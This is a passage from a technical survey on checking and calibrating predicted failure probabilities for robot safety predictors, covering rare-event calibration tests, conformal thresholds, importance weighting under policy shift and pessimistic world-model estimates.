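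This recursion has the same problem as the undiscounted safety critic, and the usual fix is again a discount. Chen and colleagues instead look ahead a random number of steps, 100 on average in their main setting, and take the worst signal seen. They only sometimes add the critic's own estimate for what comes after, and they do so less often the further they have looked. Information about a fall then reaches the earlier steps in one update instead of many. In simulation and on a real humanoid, this method predicted both the boundary of the safe states and the size of the margin better than one-step updates did. Chen and colleagues disturbed the robot at the start of each training episode to produce enough failures, so the share of failures in their data reflects that choice.

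The output is a margin, which doesn't measure how often failures happen and can hide the risk of one when outcomes are random. *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* (Rao, Jayanth and colleagues, 2026) evaluates a policy with a critic that averages over the possible next states and counts positive margins as safe. If the next state has a margin of +1 with probability 0.9 and −1 with probability 0.1, the average is +0.8, so the critic rates the current state as safe despite a 10% risk of failure. The formulation also guards against a worst-case disturbance, which helps if that disturbance covers the cause of the failure, but it still averages over the remaining randomness.

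To get a probability, we can count how often logged episodes with a given predicted margin ended in a collision, but this still requires some collisions in the data. Alternatively, a dynamics model can predict the distance itself, with a realistic spread, and a hand-written rule can then check each simulated step for contact. The margin also has to measure how close the robot is to failing. Torso height is a poor margin for falls because a robot that crouches on purpose is low but stable.

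### Choosing a method for a given log

| Method | What the log must contain | What the output means | Is it a probability? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety critic | Transitions and the step of each violation | Chance of a later violation, for a chosen policy | Only without discounting |
| Within-H labels | The step of each failure and the reason each episode ended | Chance of a failure in the next H steps under the behaviour policy | Yes, if training uses no weights or resampling |
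| Cost redistribution | A verdict on each episode | Change in the predicted outcome at each step | No, but the running prediction can be |
| Survival factors (*TraCeS*) | A verdict on each episode, preferably with checkpoints | Chance of no violation so far | Yes for the episode; the split between steps is uncertain |
| Ranking cost model (*OSIL*) | A few bad episodes and many mixed ones | How much a step resembles bad episodes | No |
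| Margin critic | A distance or similar measurement at every step | Worst margin still to come | No |

If the log marks the step of each fall, a critic with a fixed number of remaining steps is best for a safety estimate, because it gives a probability and can be trained for the target policy. Within-H labels can be used to test it. A critic trained for the behaviour policy should predict a 25-step risk that matches the share of held-out steps followed by a fall within 25 steps. If it doesn't, there is little reason to trust a critic trained the same way for the target policy.

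## How can predicted probabilities be checked when violations are rare?

A calibration test compares a critic's predicted risk of a fall within 25 steps with how often a fall followed. Such tests are routine for common events, but when events are rare, a useless predictor can get excellent scores, and the test data may contain too few failures to reveal a prediction that is wrong by a factor of two.

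### Calibration and discrimination

*Recalibration Methods for Improved Clinical Utility of Risk Scores* gives the standard definition. A risk score S for an outcome Y is calibrated if

P(Y = 1 | S = r) = r for every r from 0 to 1,

so 2% of the steps with a predicted hazard of 2% should end in a fall. *Confidence Calibration in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025) applies the same definition to robots that report their own confidence.

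*Calibration*, an article on clinical risk models, also describes less demanding tests, such as mean calibration, which requires only that the average prediction match the overall failure rate. *Weighted metrics are required when evaluating the performance of prediction models* expresses this comparison as the ratio of observed to expected events. For a termination predictor, the expected number of falls is the sum of the predicted hazards over the test steps. A ratio of 2 means the robot fell twice as often as predicted.

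A slightly stricter test fits a straight line to the log-odds,

ln(h / (1 − h)) = a + b · ln(p / (1 − p)),

where p is the predicted hazard and h the actual one. A calibrated predictor has an intercept a of 0 and a slope b of 1. A slope below 1 means that the predictions are too extreme, and a slope above 1 that they are too close to the average. (Statisticians usually estimate the intercept with the slope fixed at 1. A positive value then means that the predictor underestimates risk overall.)

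The strictest standard requires the predicted probability to be correct for every state-action pair, which is impossible to confirm with a log of ordinary size.

A predictor can discriminate well between steps even when its probabilities are wrong. In the example of the walking robot that sometimes stumbles, the true hazard is 20% during a stumble and 0.02% otherwise, and a predictor that outputs these two values has an AUROC of 0.90. The predictor trained with a penalty on large weights outputs 2.7% and 0.09% instead, but its AUROC is still 0.90 because it ranks the steps in the same order.

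AUROC can also be high when most alarms are false. Precision reveals this because it measures the share of alarms that are followed by a failure, while recall measures the share of failures that the alarms catch. *Collision Risk Estimation via Loss Prediction in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025) reports both AUROC and average precision for collision predictors. One had an AUROC of 0.76 but an average precision of only 0.17, while the best had 0.90 and 0.62.

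In *CalVLA*, Godwin (2026) retrained a robot policy so that its confidence in its own actions would be lower in failed attempts. The AUROC rose from 0.45 to 0.74, but Godwin lists calibration as still untested.

### Scores that look good for useless predictors

Suppose the test data are a fifth of the walking robot's log, or 2,000 episodes with about 190,400 steps and 190 falls. The table compares four predictors, each of which predicts a constant hazard across all steps.

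| Predicted hazard | Expected calibration error | Brier score | Log loss | Falls expected (190 observed) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.001 | 0.0010000 | infinite | 0 |
| 0.0001 | 0.0009 | 0.0009998 | 0.0093 | 19 |
| 0.001 (true) | 0 | 0.0009990 | 0.0079 | 190 |
| 0.01 | 0.009 | 0.0010800 | 0.0146 | 1,904 |

If the true hazard of a fall is 0.001, a predictor that always outputs zero has a calibration error of 0.001, which would be excellent for a common event. Its Brier score is also 0.001, compared with 0.000999 for a predictor that outputs the true hazard. Neither number shows that the first predictor misses every fall.

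The Brier score and the log loss (the usual training loss, averaged over the test steps) are both proper scores, meaning that no prediction does better on average than the true probability. The log loss is much more sensitive to errors in small probabilities. Underestimating the hazard tenfold raises the Brier score by 0.08% and the log loss by 18%. If the predicted hazard is exactly zero, a single fall makes the log loss infinite. Many programs replace zero with a tiny number, which hides the problem. If that number is 0.0000001, the log loss is 0.016, twice what it would be for the true hazard.

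The log loss can also mislead when failures are few, because a couple of badly missed falls can decide which model looks better. A fall with a predicted hazard of one in a million adds 13.8 to the total, twice as much as a fall with a predicted hazard of one in a thousand. The counts in the last column of the table are easier to interpret, and anyone who reports a score should report them too.

A constant prediction is also a useful baseline. *Temporal Difference Calibration in Sequential Tasks* (Francis-Meretzki, Mutti and colleagues, 2026) splits the Brier score into a part that measures calibration and a part that measures how well the predictions separate successes from failures. A predictor that always gives the average success rate is perfectly calibrated but separates nothing, so a trained predictor with a worse Brier score than this baseline has failed.

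Some trained predictors fail this test. In Francis-Meretzki and colleagues' data from a real Franka robot arm, every task has 30 successes and 30 failures, so always predicting 50% gives a Brier score of 0.25. On new tasks, three predictors trained with the usual cross-entropy loss scored 0.288, 0.248 and 0.243. Training them with a recursion like that of a safety critic improved the scores to 0.215, 0.229 and 0.228. For the second predictor, however, AUROC fell from 0.59 to 0.51, close to guessing, so its better Brier score must have come from better calibration.

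### What a handful of failures can show

The number of failures in a test varies by chance. If failures are rare and independent, the count follows a Poisson distribution, and ten observed failures give a 95% interval of about 4.8 to 18.4 for the expected number in a test of that size. A model that predicted 20 failures is therefore probably wrong, but a model that predicted 5 may be right.

For a larger observed count n, the interval extends about 2√n in each direction, which is a fraction 2/√n of the count. The walking robot's 190 falls in the test data give an interval of 164 to 219, or roughly 14% either way. A robot that fell a tenth as often would have about 20 falls and an interval of 12 to 31. Checking the overall risk to within 10% takes about 400 failures.

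A test without failures doesn't rule out a substantial risk. If the true failure rate were 0.3% per episode, 1,000 episodes would pass without a failure 5% of the time (0.997^1000 is about 0.05). In general, the upper 95% confidence limit on the failure rate after n episodes without a failure is about 3/n. A thousand such episodes can't distinguish a predicted risk of 0.1% from one of 0.001%, although the first implies a hundred times as many failures.

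### Counting episodes instead of steps

These intervals assume independent failures, but violations within one episode usually have a common cause. The wheeled robot needs 20 steps to cross a forbidden patch of floor, so ten crossings produce 200 steps marked as violations. Treating those steps as independent events gives an uncertainty of 14% either way, but with only ten crossings, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about half to almost twice the observed rate.

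Labels that look ahead, such as "falls within 25 steps", have the same problem because they turn each fall into many positive rows. For the walking robot, an interval based on rows would be nearly five times too narrow.

The remedy is to keep each episode whole. *SafeDojo*, for example, puts each episode entirely in training or validation, so neighbouring blocks of actions from one episode can't end up in both. To get a 95% interval, we can use the bootstrap, which draws episodes at random from the test set, with replacement, until there are as many as before, computes the score, and repeats this a thousand times or more. The interval is the middle 95% of the scores. The bootstrap doesn't work when the test set has no failures, because every redrawn set also has none and the interval shrinks to zero. The 3/n rule is better in that case.

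Resampling whole units can change a conclusion. Godwin trained on 11,378 pairs of observations but tested on only 100 starting configurations, which it resampled. The new method beat a simple linear predictor by 0.096 in AUROC, with an interval from −0.01 to 0.20, so the advantage may be due to chance. The collision study resampled its 150 driving scenes, which gave an interval from 0.11 to 0.26 for its average precision of 0.17.

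### Finding an error that the average hides

The first check is to compare the sum of the predicted probabilities with the number of violations that occur. For the stumbling robot, the flattened predictor's probabilities sum to about 190 falls over the test data, and 190 falls occur, so the predictor passes this test of mean calibration.

Next, group the steps by predicted hazard and compare the counts within each group.

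| Predicted hazard | Steps | Falls expected | Falls observed | 95% interval for the observed count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.09% | 189,600 | 170 | 38 | 27 to 52 |
| 2.7% | 760 | 21 | 152 | 129 to 178 |

The predicted probabilities imply more than four times as many falls as occurred on ordinary steps, but only a seventh as many as occurred during stumbles. Both errors are far too large to be due to chance.

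Standard ways of grouping would miss this. Ten equal-width bins from 0% to 100% put every step in the first bin, where the errors cancel and the expected calibration error is about zero. Ten bins of 19,000 steps each do little better. The stumbles make up only 4% of the riskiest bin, and the calibration error is barely above 0.001. It works better to choose bins with similar numbers of expected failures, and to merge any bin with fewer than about ten observed failures.

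*Beyond the Cube* (2026) studies collisions between objects in space, which have similarly small probabilities. Its predictions span a factor of about a hundred, so it compares them with observed frequencies on logarithmic scales, where a tenfold error looks equally large at any level of risk. It also reports the share of real collisions that had a predicted risk of exactly zero. This share is worth reporting for constraint violations too, because no later multiplication or weighting can recover events predicted at zero. The paper also warns that a probability for the next interval has to be compared with events in that interval. In a robot's log, a shift of one row is enough to pair predictions with the wrong interval.

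The check should then concentrate on the risk levels that affect decisions. If a controller stops the robot whenever the predicted risk exceeds 30%, calibration matters most between perhaps 20% and 40%. For a cost estimate, it matters most in the groups that will contribute most of the target policy's failures. If that policy often stumbles, this is the group in the 2.7% row.

### Recalibration with few failures

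If the check finds an error, a correction fitted to held-out data may fix it. The simplest correction, the intercept-only method, adds a constant to every predicted log-odds. It suits a predictor that ranks steps well but gives probabilities that are too high or too low overall, for example after training on balanced data. The 95% interval for the corrected odds extends by a factor of about 1.9 either way with ten held-out failures, and about 1.2 with 100.

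Adjusting only the intercept can't correct the flattened predictor, because its total is already right. Platt scaling also fits a slope. Here the best fit is a slope of 2.08 and an intercept of 6.07, which turns 2.7% back into 20% and 0.09% back into 0.02%. The number of failures needed to estimate the slope depends on how widely the predictions vary. In this example, 20 falls would determine it to within about 0.3, because the two predicted hazards are far apart. If all the predictions were within a factor of two of each other, even 100 falls would leave an uncertainty of about ±1.

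Isotonic regression fits a step function that never decreases as the score rises. It assumes no particular curve, but it needs many more failures. Each new level has to begin at a failure, so ten failures allow at most ten levels above zero, most of them based on one or two failures. The fit assigns a hazard of exactly zero to every time step that scores below the lowest-scoring failure.

As a rough guide, an intercept-only correction is worth trying with about ten failures, Platt scaling with several dozen at clearly different risk levels, and isotonic regression with several hundred. Testing the correction requires separate failures. If training takes 60% of the walking robot's log, about 190 falls each are left for recalibration and testing, or about 19 each for a robot that falls a tenth as often.

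Temperature scaling, a popular method, is a poor choice for correcting a wrong base rate. It divides all log-odds by one number, the temperature, so a prediction of 0.5 stays at 0.5 at any temperature. The predictor trained on balanced data gives 0.5 where the true hazard is 0.001, and temperature scaling can't correct that error.

### Measured calibration of safety predictors

Few studies have checked the probabilities of safety predictors in this way. In *Chance-Constrained MPPI under State and Dynamic Object Prediction Uncertainty*, Serfling, Doll and Radkhah-Lens (2026) write that such checks remain uncommon for robot motion planners, even those designed to keep the collision probability below a limit. They propose using the Brier score and log loss for these checks.

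Many safety critics don't output a probability that could be checked. Jang, Park and colleagues (2025) note in *EigenSafe* that learned critics usually output a substitute value with no fixed relation to the chance of staying safe. Their method learns the factor by which the survival probability shrinks at each step in the long run, which would be 0.999 for the walking robot. It also learns a relative safety score for each state, but only up to an unknown constant multiple, so the score would still need calibration against observed failures.

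*Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance* (2026) tests a critic that classifies actions as feasible or infeasible. On three simulated tasks, the critic had classified the action as feasible in 12.5% to 25.7% of the steps that preceded a violation. This is a useful measure of missed danger, but it doesn't give the probability that an action classified as feasible will be followed by a violation.

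*Calibrated Predictive Safety for Heterogeneous Robots* (2026) describes the closest match to a cost head on a world model. Zhong, Liu and Wang, who work for a robotics company, trained a model to predict whether a simulated robot arm will collide within two seconds. About 11% of the examples are collisions, partly because the team collected data with a deliberately under-trained policy. Adding a calibration term to the training loss reduced the expected calibration error from 0.14 to 0.04, while AUROC hardly changed (0.87 and 0.88).

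The improvement is large, but the initial average error of 0.14 was higher than the collision rate of 11.4%, perhaps partly because the model was trained with focal loss. The final Brier score was 0.08, compared with 0.10 for always predicting the collision rate. A rule-based detector scored 0.19 and a model that saw a single image scored 0.15, both worse than the constant prediction.

In a separate analysis of 1,000 predictions, temperature scaling reduced the calibration error of Zhong and colleagues' full model from 0.072 to 0.052. With 15 bins of about 67 predictions each, even a perfectly calibrated model would have an error of 0.02 or 0.03 by chance, so the real error after scaling is probably smaller than 0.052.

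Mao, Umasudhan and Ruchkin (2025), in *How Safe Will I Be Given What I Saw?*, provide the largest set of measurements. They trained eight kinds of predictor, half of them with a world model that forecasts future images or latent states. The predictors use camera images to predict whether a simulated racing car, a simulated cart with a balancing pole, or a small physical car will be safe a given number of steps later. Recalibration lowered the expected calibration error in 71 of 72 combinations of predictor, task and horizon. For one world model, the error fell from 0.26 to 0.01 on the cart at 30 steps, but only from 0.22 to 0.15 on the physical car at 90 steps.

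The direction of these results is clearer than their size. The expected calibration error of any set of predictions can't exceed the square root of their Brier score. But for one predictor on the cart, Mao and colleagues list a calibration error of 0.74 and a Brier score of 0.19, whose square root is 0.44. These two figures can't describe the same predictions. The training data also had equal numbers of safe and unsafe examples, so recalibration may mostly have undone the effect of that balancing.

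*CoSel* (2026) checks a driving system's predictions on 22 simulated routes. It compares the predicted risk of 15 possible trajectories per video frame with how often they would have hit another road user. The average error was between 0.07 and 0.08. The system overestimated risk in the middle range. When it predicted a 35% risk, 24% of the trajectories would have hit another road user, and when it predicted 75%, 57% would have.

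At the low end, by contrast, the predictions underestimated the risk. When the car relied on its own sensors, 7.1% of the trajectories with a predicted risk of zero included a collision. Adding roadside sensors reduced this to 2.9%, and adding the plans of other vehicles reduced it to 2.4%. A reader couldn't tell from an average calibration error of 0.07 that "zero risk" can mean one collision in 14 trajectories. The intervals around these figures could be wide, because the roughly 89,000 trajectories come from only 22 routes.

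None of these studies tests hazards as low as the walking robot's 0.1% per step. An error of 0.04 is respectable when 11% of cases are collisions, but it is forty times the walking robot's hazard.

### What conformal methods guarantee

Conformal prediction instead guarantees an error rate for a threshold, whether or not the scores are calibrated probabilities. Suppose we have 19 recorded failures and the highest risk score that each reached beforehand. If a twentieth failure comes from the same source, its score is equally likely to have any rank among the 20, so it has a 1 in 20 chance of being the lowest. An alarm threshold set at the lowest of the 19 scores will therefore miss a new failure at most 5% of the time.

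The argument assumes only exchangeability, which means that the old and new cases could swap places without changing the probabilities. But the guarantee is an average over all failures, so the alarm may catch every forward fall and miss most sideways ones. Guaranteeing a miss rate of at most 1% also requires at least 99 failures, and 0.1% requires at least 999.

Most failure detectors for robots calibrate their thresholds on successful attempts, which are much easier to collect than failures. According to Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing*, the usual guarantee therefore limits false alarms but not missed failures. They use a related method that limits both at once, with 90% confidence, and counts a failure as caught only if the alarm comes no later than the moment the attempt goes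 wrong. If the calibration data can't support the requested limits, the method gives no threshold.

Podolinsky and colleagues' method declined to return a threshold in 4 to 7 of 14 runs, depending on the limits. On new episodes of familiar tasks, both limits held in every run that received a threshold. A standard conformal method always returned a threshold but stayed within its false-alarm limit in only 57% to 71% of runs. On unfamiliar tasks, where exchangeability fails, the false-alarm limit held in 40% to 86% of runs for Podolinsky and colleagues' method and in at most 21% for the standard one. Declining is sensible when failures are scarce. Even if a detector caught every failure in the calibration data, showing with 90% confidence that it catches 90% of failures would take at least 22 of them, and showing that it catches 99% would take at least 230.

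Limits on both kinds of error also give a lower bound on how often an alarm is right. If π is the share of episodes that fail, β the guaranteed share of failures caught and α the limit on false alarms, then

P(failure | alarm) ≥ πβ / (πβ + (1 − π)α).

With a detection rate of β = 0.8 and a false-alarm rate of α = 0.1, at least 89% of alarms are correct if half the episodes fail. This lower bound drops to 46% for the walking robot, whose failure rate is π = 9.5%, and to 7% if only 1% of episodes fail. Because the bound depends on π, a conformal threshold can't replace an estimate of the failure rate.

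Mao and colleagues use conformal prediction to put limits on the calibration error. They sort the predictions into bins, resample each bin many times, and take a high quantile of the gap between the average prediction and the observed frequency. The limits averaged 0.09 for the racing car, 0.04 for the cart and 0.06 for the physical car. They contained the test errors 96% to 99% of the time, against a target of 95%. Limits of this size are informative when the predicted chance of safety is 70%, but not when the predicted hazard is around 0.001, because a margin of 0.04 would allow anything from no risk to forty times the predicted risk.

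Exchangeability is hard to maintain once a predictor starts to influence the robot. *When World Models Lie* (2026) proves a conformal guarantee for a safety filter but acknowledges that the filter can invalidate it by triggering recovery actions that may be absent from the calibration data. *Koopman Control Barrier Filters in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) drops the conformal safety theorems of its earlier versions. Those theorems assumed exchangeability, which fails when the policy changes, and the calibration sets were too small for the required threshold to exist. An earlier version reported no violations on a task where a cart balances a pole, but the corrected evaluation found violations on about 14% of steps with the same learning method.

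## What if a new policy goes where the log holds few failures?

A predictor can pass every calibration test on the log and still be badly wrong about a new policy. Calibration depends on how often each situation comes up, and the new policy changes those frequencies even if the robot and its surroundings stay the same.

### Calibrated on the log, wrong for the new policy

Suppose that 99% of the steps in the walking robot's log are slow walking, with a hazard of 0.0005, and 1% are running, with a hazard of 0.0505. The average hazard is

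0.99 × 0.0005 + 0.01 × 0.0505 = 0.001.

A predictor that outputs 0.001 at every step is calibrated on this log, because the steps to which it gives a hazard of 0.1% end in a fall 0.1% of the time. Now take a target policy that runs half the time. Its hazard is

0.5 × 0.0005 + 0.5 × 0.0505 = 0.0255,

about 25 times the prediction. If it switches evenly between the two gaits, 93% of its 100-step episodes end in a fall, while the predictor still implies 9.5%.

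A predictor that gave each gait its own hazard would stay calibrated for any mixture of the two. Miscalibration comes from giving the same hazard to steps with different risks. Every learned predictor does this to some extent, and we can't find all the places where it happens from the log.

In *Calibrated for Which Policy?*, Mittal and Gupta (2026) tested such a shift on a released world model of a robot arm. They calibrated error ranges that should contain the true next image (in compressed form) 90% of the time. The calibration data favoured small arm movements and the test data favoured large ones. As the difference between the two grew, the ranges contained the true image 82%, then 69%, then 55% of the time. The world model did not change, but its errors were larger for larger movements. The shift was artificial, since both datasets were drawn from the same 192 real transitions. The ranges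 could fail more often under a policy that also reached new states.

### Weighting the log to resemble the new policy

Importance weighting corrects the proportions. Each test step gets a weight w, which is its gait's share of the target policy's steps divided by that gait's share of the log. Running steps get 0.50/0.01 = 50, and walking steps get 0.50/0.99, or about 0.5. A test set made from a fifth of the log holds about 96 falls from running and 94 from walking. After weighting, these count as about 4,850 falls in 190,400 steps, which gives the correct rate of 0.0255.

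*When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (2026), a study of language models that grade answers, states the general rule that, with exact weights, the expected weighted Brier score or log loss on the old data equals the expected score on the new data. We can therefore recalibrate a predictor on the weighted log. In the example, this would raise the output from 0.001 to 0.0255 at every step, which is correct on average for this target policy but not for the next one.

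The weights are harder to get outside a worked example. For a state s and action a, Mittal and Gupta split the weight into two ratios:

w(s, a) = [d_target(s) / d_log(s)] × [π_target(a | s) / π_log(a | s)].

The first ratio compares how often each policy visits the state. For a policy that has never run, that frequency has to come from rollouts in the dynamics model, so the model's errors also affect the weights. The second ratio compares how likely each policy is to choose the action, so it requires knowing or estimating the behaviour policy.

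A classifier can estimate both ratios at once. It trains on equal numbers of state-action pairs from the log and from the target policy, and outputs the probability h that a pair came from the target policy. The weight is h / (1 − h). In Mittal and Gupta's hardest test, weights learned this way raised coverage from 55% to 90.9%, compared with 91.0% for exact weights. But the classifier's only feature was the size of the movement, which Mittal and Gupta had also used to create the shift.

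Their guarantee also suits common events better than rare ones. Coverage can fall short of 90% by at most the total variation distance between the true target distribution and the one the weights imply. In their tests, this distance was at most 0.9%. An error of that size hardly matters for a 90% range, but it is nine times the walking robot's hazard.

Weighting on fewer inputs simplifies the problem but can miss differences that matter. In the running example, weights based on the predictor's output alone would all be 1 and change nothing, because the output is 0.001 for every step under both policies. *Sketched Calibration for Conformal Prediction under Covariate Shift* (2026) warns more generally that two datasets can look identical once inputs are merged, even though their outcomes differ.

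### How few failures carry the weight

Weighting reduces the effective sample size. According to *Sketched Calibration*, m weighted points are worth about m / (1 + χ²) unweighted ones, where 1 + χ² is the average of w² over the log. In its example, shifting one input by 2.5 standard deviations reduces the effective sample size to less than 1/500 of the actual size. For the running policy, the average of w² is about 25, so the effective size of the test data is about 4% of their actual size.

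Clipping and tempering are two common ways to limit the large weights. Clipping replaces every weight above a limit with the limit. Tempering raises each weight to a power below 1. *Handling covariate shift by model averaging* (2026) describes tempering as a trade-off between correcting the shift and keeping the estimate stable. The table shows how each method affects the running example.

| Weights | Estimated hazard (true value 0.0255) | Effective share of the test data |
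|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0010 | 100% |
| Clipped at 5 | 0.0050 | 60% |
| Square root of each weight | 0.0051 | 60% |
| Full | 0.0255 | 4% |

Both remedies make the sample look fifteen times as large and the robot five times as safe. Limiting the weights removes the failures that matter most to the new policy, because those failures have large weights. Mittal and Gupta saw a milder form of this effect when they clipped the weights at 5. The effective sample rose from 73 to 125 points, but coverage fell from 90.9% to 83.8%. They also cap the classifier's output at 0.95, which limits the weights to 19. This cap was harmless in their tests, where the largest true weight was 20, but it would lower the running policy's estimated hazard to 0.014.

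With full weights, the 96 falls while running account for 99% of the weighted falls, which is still enough to estimate the hazard to within about 20%. If running made up only 0.01% of the log, the test data would hold about 19 running steps, each with a weight of 5,000. There would be a 37% chance that those steps included no falls, in which case the estimated hazard would be 0.00025, a hundredth of the true value. One fall would give 0.027 and two would give 0.053. A report that mentions only the 190,400 test steps would hide how much the estimate depends on one or two falls. The guarantee for weighted risk estimates in *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) has an error term that grows in proportion to the largest possible weight.

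Weighting whole episodes is even worse, because an episode's weight is the product of its steps' action ratios. If both policies choose between walking and running independently at each step, the effective sample size of 2,000 test episodes is about three after two steps and less than one after three steps.

### Outcomes that no weight can supply

If the log contains no running, the weight for running is 0.50/0, and there is no row to apply it to. The weighted hazard is then based on walking alone, which gives 0.0005 with a narrow interval. That interval is misleading because the log has no data on running, which makes up half of the target policy's steps. Without further assumptions, the policy's hazard could be anywhere from 0.00025 to 0.50025.

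Mittal and Gupta's guarantee excludes this case by requiring the log to cover everything the target policy does. It also requires the same state and action to have the same consequences as in the log. If a classifier can tell some of the target policy's steps from logged ones with near certainty, the log may not cover those steps.

A world model predicts an outcome even for actions missing from the log, and it may wrongly predict a harmless one. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) shows this with a simulated car that must avoid two regions. The training data never showed the car entering one of them. When the model simulated driving into that region, the car's predicted position jumped to a safe place elsewhere, where even a perfect cost predictor would report no violation. Determining the true outcome in such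 cases requires new information, which may come from physics, from similar situations, or from carrying out the missing actions, as CureWM does with its altered demonstrations.

### Deliberate overestimation from 2020 to 2022

Where data are thin, a common response is to overestimate the danger on purpose. Bharadhwaj, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration*, did this by adding a term to the usual training loss of a safety critic Q:

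α · ( E[Q(s, a_log)] − E[Q(s, a_π)] ) + ½ E[ (Q(s, a_log) − y)² ].

Here a_log is the logged action, a_π is the action that the current policy would choose in the same state, and y is the usual training target. The added term lowers the predicted risk of logged actions and raises that of the policy's own actions. If the log contains action a with frequency μ(a) and the policy chooses it with frequency π(a), setting the derivative to zero gives

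Q(a) = y(a) + α · ( π(a)/μ(a) − 1 ).

The ratio π(a)/μ(a) is the importance weight again. In the example of walking and running, if we ignore later steps and set α = 0.001, the estimate for running rises from 0.0505 to 0.0995, while the estimate for walking falls from 0.0005 to nearly zero. Averaged over the target policy's actions, the estimated hazard is 0.050, twice the true value. A larger α would raise it further, and we cannot determine the right α from the log. For an action that the log lacks, μ(a) is zero and only the form of the network limits the estimate.

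In Bharadhwaj and colleagues' method, a robot drew a new action, up to 100 times, whenever the critic's estimate exceeded a threshold. In five simulated tasks, such as pushing an upright block without toppling it, the method led to as few as half the failures during training that earlier methods did. An ensemble of ordinary critics also reached a failure rate near zero, but later. Even with the permitted failure rate set to 0, some failures occurred, mostly early in training, when the critic was inaccurate.

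They also prove that, with high probability, the failure probability of each updated policy is at most

χ + ζ − Δ/(1 − γ) + √(2δ) · γ · ε / (1 − γ)².

In this formula, χ is the permitted failure probability, ζ the sampling error, Δ the average overestimate, δ the limit on how far one update can move the policy, and ε the largest change in average risk that the new actions cause in any state. With γ = 0.99 and δ = 0.01, the formula's last term is 1,400 times ε, so the bound often exceeds 1 and places no limit on the failure probability. Its form still shows that the guarantee weakens as the new policy moves further from the one that produced the data.

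The robust cross-entropy method of Liu and colleagues, also from 2020, applies pessimism to the dynamics model. It trains four or five networks, each on 80% of the data, simulates every candidate plan with all of them, and scores its cost as

Σ β^t · max_b c(s_{t+1}^b),

where b numbers the networks. If one network out of five predicts a collision, the average cost at that step is 0.2 but the maximum is 1. In all four navigation tasks, the method caused fewer violations than the two other planners mentioned earlier. However, those planners used the same networks and the same way of sampling from them, so the comparison doesn't isolate the benefit of taking the maximum. The score isn't a cost estimate either. With β = 0.4, a violation five steps later counts for 1% of an immediate one.

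*Constrained Policy Optimization via Bayesian World Models* (As, Usmanova and colleagues, 2022) introduced LAMBDA, which takes a maximum over whole models. LAMBDA draws five sets of weights for a world model from an approximate posterior, a distribution over the weights that fit the data. It simulates the policy with each set and keeps the largest estimate of total cost. It also keeps the largest estimate of reward, to encourage exploration. LAMBDA was the only method tested that stayed within the cost limit in all six tasks of the Safety Gym benchmark, although in one of them it never learned to push a box to its goal. It also found safer and better policies than a version that averaged the five models. This result is more direct evidence for using the worst case than the comparison of planners is.

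LAMBDA assumes that the true dynamics are among the plausible models. If the true dynamics were like a sixth draw from the same distribution as the five models, the largest of the five cost estimates would be at least as high as the true cost five times out of six. But if all five models miss the same danger, even the largest estimate will leave it out.

### When the models agree and are wrong

Five networks trained on the same failure-free log all learn to predict no failures. Their predictions may differ in unfamiliar situations because they started from different random weights, but this isn't guaranteed. If their predicted hazards for running are 0.0001, 0.0001, 0.0002, 0.0002 and 0.0003, even the worst case, 0.0003, is less than a hundredth of the true 0.0505.

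Seo and colleagues use disagreement more directly. Their safety filter treats a simulated step as a failure if an ensemble's disagreement about it exceeds a threshold. The measure excludes randomness that all the members predict, so a step with a random outcome doesn't count as unfamiliar if the members predict the same odds. In simulation and on a real robot arm, the filter steered robots away from failures that were missing from the training data.

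They set the threshold using only familiar recordings, so the guarantee limits false alarms but not missed dangers, as with most of the conformal detectors described earlier. The share of flagged episodes would also be a poor estimate of risk, because if 1% of ordinary steps exceed the threshold independently, 63% of ordinary 100-step episodes contain at least one false alarm.

*When World Models Lie* describes a case in which ensemble disagreement failed. A world model learned from 1,500 recorded drives of a simulated car, and the test added a slippery zone where the car moved 1.5 times as fast. Disagreement stayed low throughout, and the car crashed with Seo and colleagues' filter in place. The proposed alternative compares each prediction with the sensor readings that follow and becomes more cautious as the error grows. It steered the car clear of the obstacle, but it needs observations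 from the actual run, so it can't help assess a policy beforehand. The test also changed the physics rather than the policy, which is harsher than changing the policy alone.

Disagreement within an ensemble is sometimes a useful warning. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields*, the ensemble's spread rose on unfamiliar terrain, and its pessimistic safety estimate dropped before falls. But that ensemble had learned from many falls under varied conditions, which a failure-free log lacks.

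### Choosing a model by its held-out error

Another response to a change in conditions is to fit two models and keep the better one. In *Calibration-Risk Routing for Controlled World-Model Adaptation*, Zhang, Zheng and Zhang (2026) start with a simulator and 10,000 transitions from a robot that behaves differently from the simulated one. One model corrects the simulator, and the other learns from the new data alone. Their method, MC-WM, keeps the one with the lower error on a held-out tenth of the data.

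The "calibration risk" in the title is an average error in the predicted next state and reward, so it doesn't measure whether predicted probabilities are right. The held-out data also come from random actions, and a model that predicts the results of those actions well may do badly on the actions a trained policy takes.

They tested three changes to simulated robots, with ten training runs each. For a four-legged robot that had lost half its actuators, choosing the model automatically clearly raised the reward compared with forcing the other model. The other two differences in reward could be due to chance, as could all three differences in violations. For the four-legged robot, the best estimate was 0.72 more violations per episode with the chosen model, with an interval from 0.05 fewer to 1.60 more. The full method caused fewer violations than a standard algorithm without a world model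 in all three tests, but this doesn't show that choosing the model was the reason.

MC-WM ignores its termination classifier unless more than 2% of the recorded steps are terminations, because too few examples would make the classifier unreliable. This rule is reasonable for MC-WM's one-step rollouts, but terminations make up only 0.1% of the walking robot's recorded steps, so in a full simulation the robot would never fall.

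### Pessimism inside the predictor or in a separate margin

A pessimistic estimate is no longer a probability, even if it lies between 0 and 1. Suppose five models estimate a policy's total cost, and their estimates follow a bell curve with mean 2.0 and standard deviation 0.3. The largest of the five will be about 2.35 on average. With twenty models it would be about 2.56, although neither the robot nor the log has changed. The receding-horizon critic has the same problem, because its "conservative probability" is an average of only its more pessimistic members. If five members give survival chances of 0.99, 0.99, 0.98, 0.97 and 0.80, the full average implies a 5% risk of a fall and the average of the lowest two implies 12%, so at most one of these can match the observed frequency.

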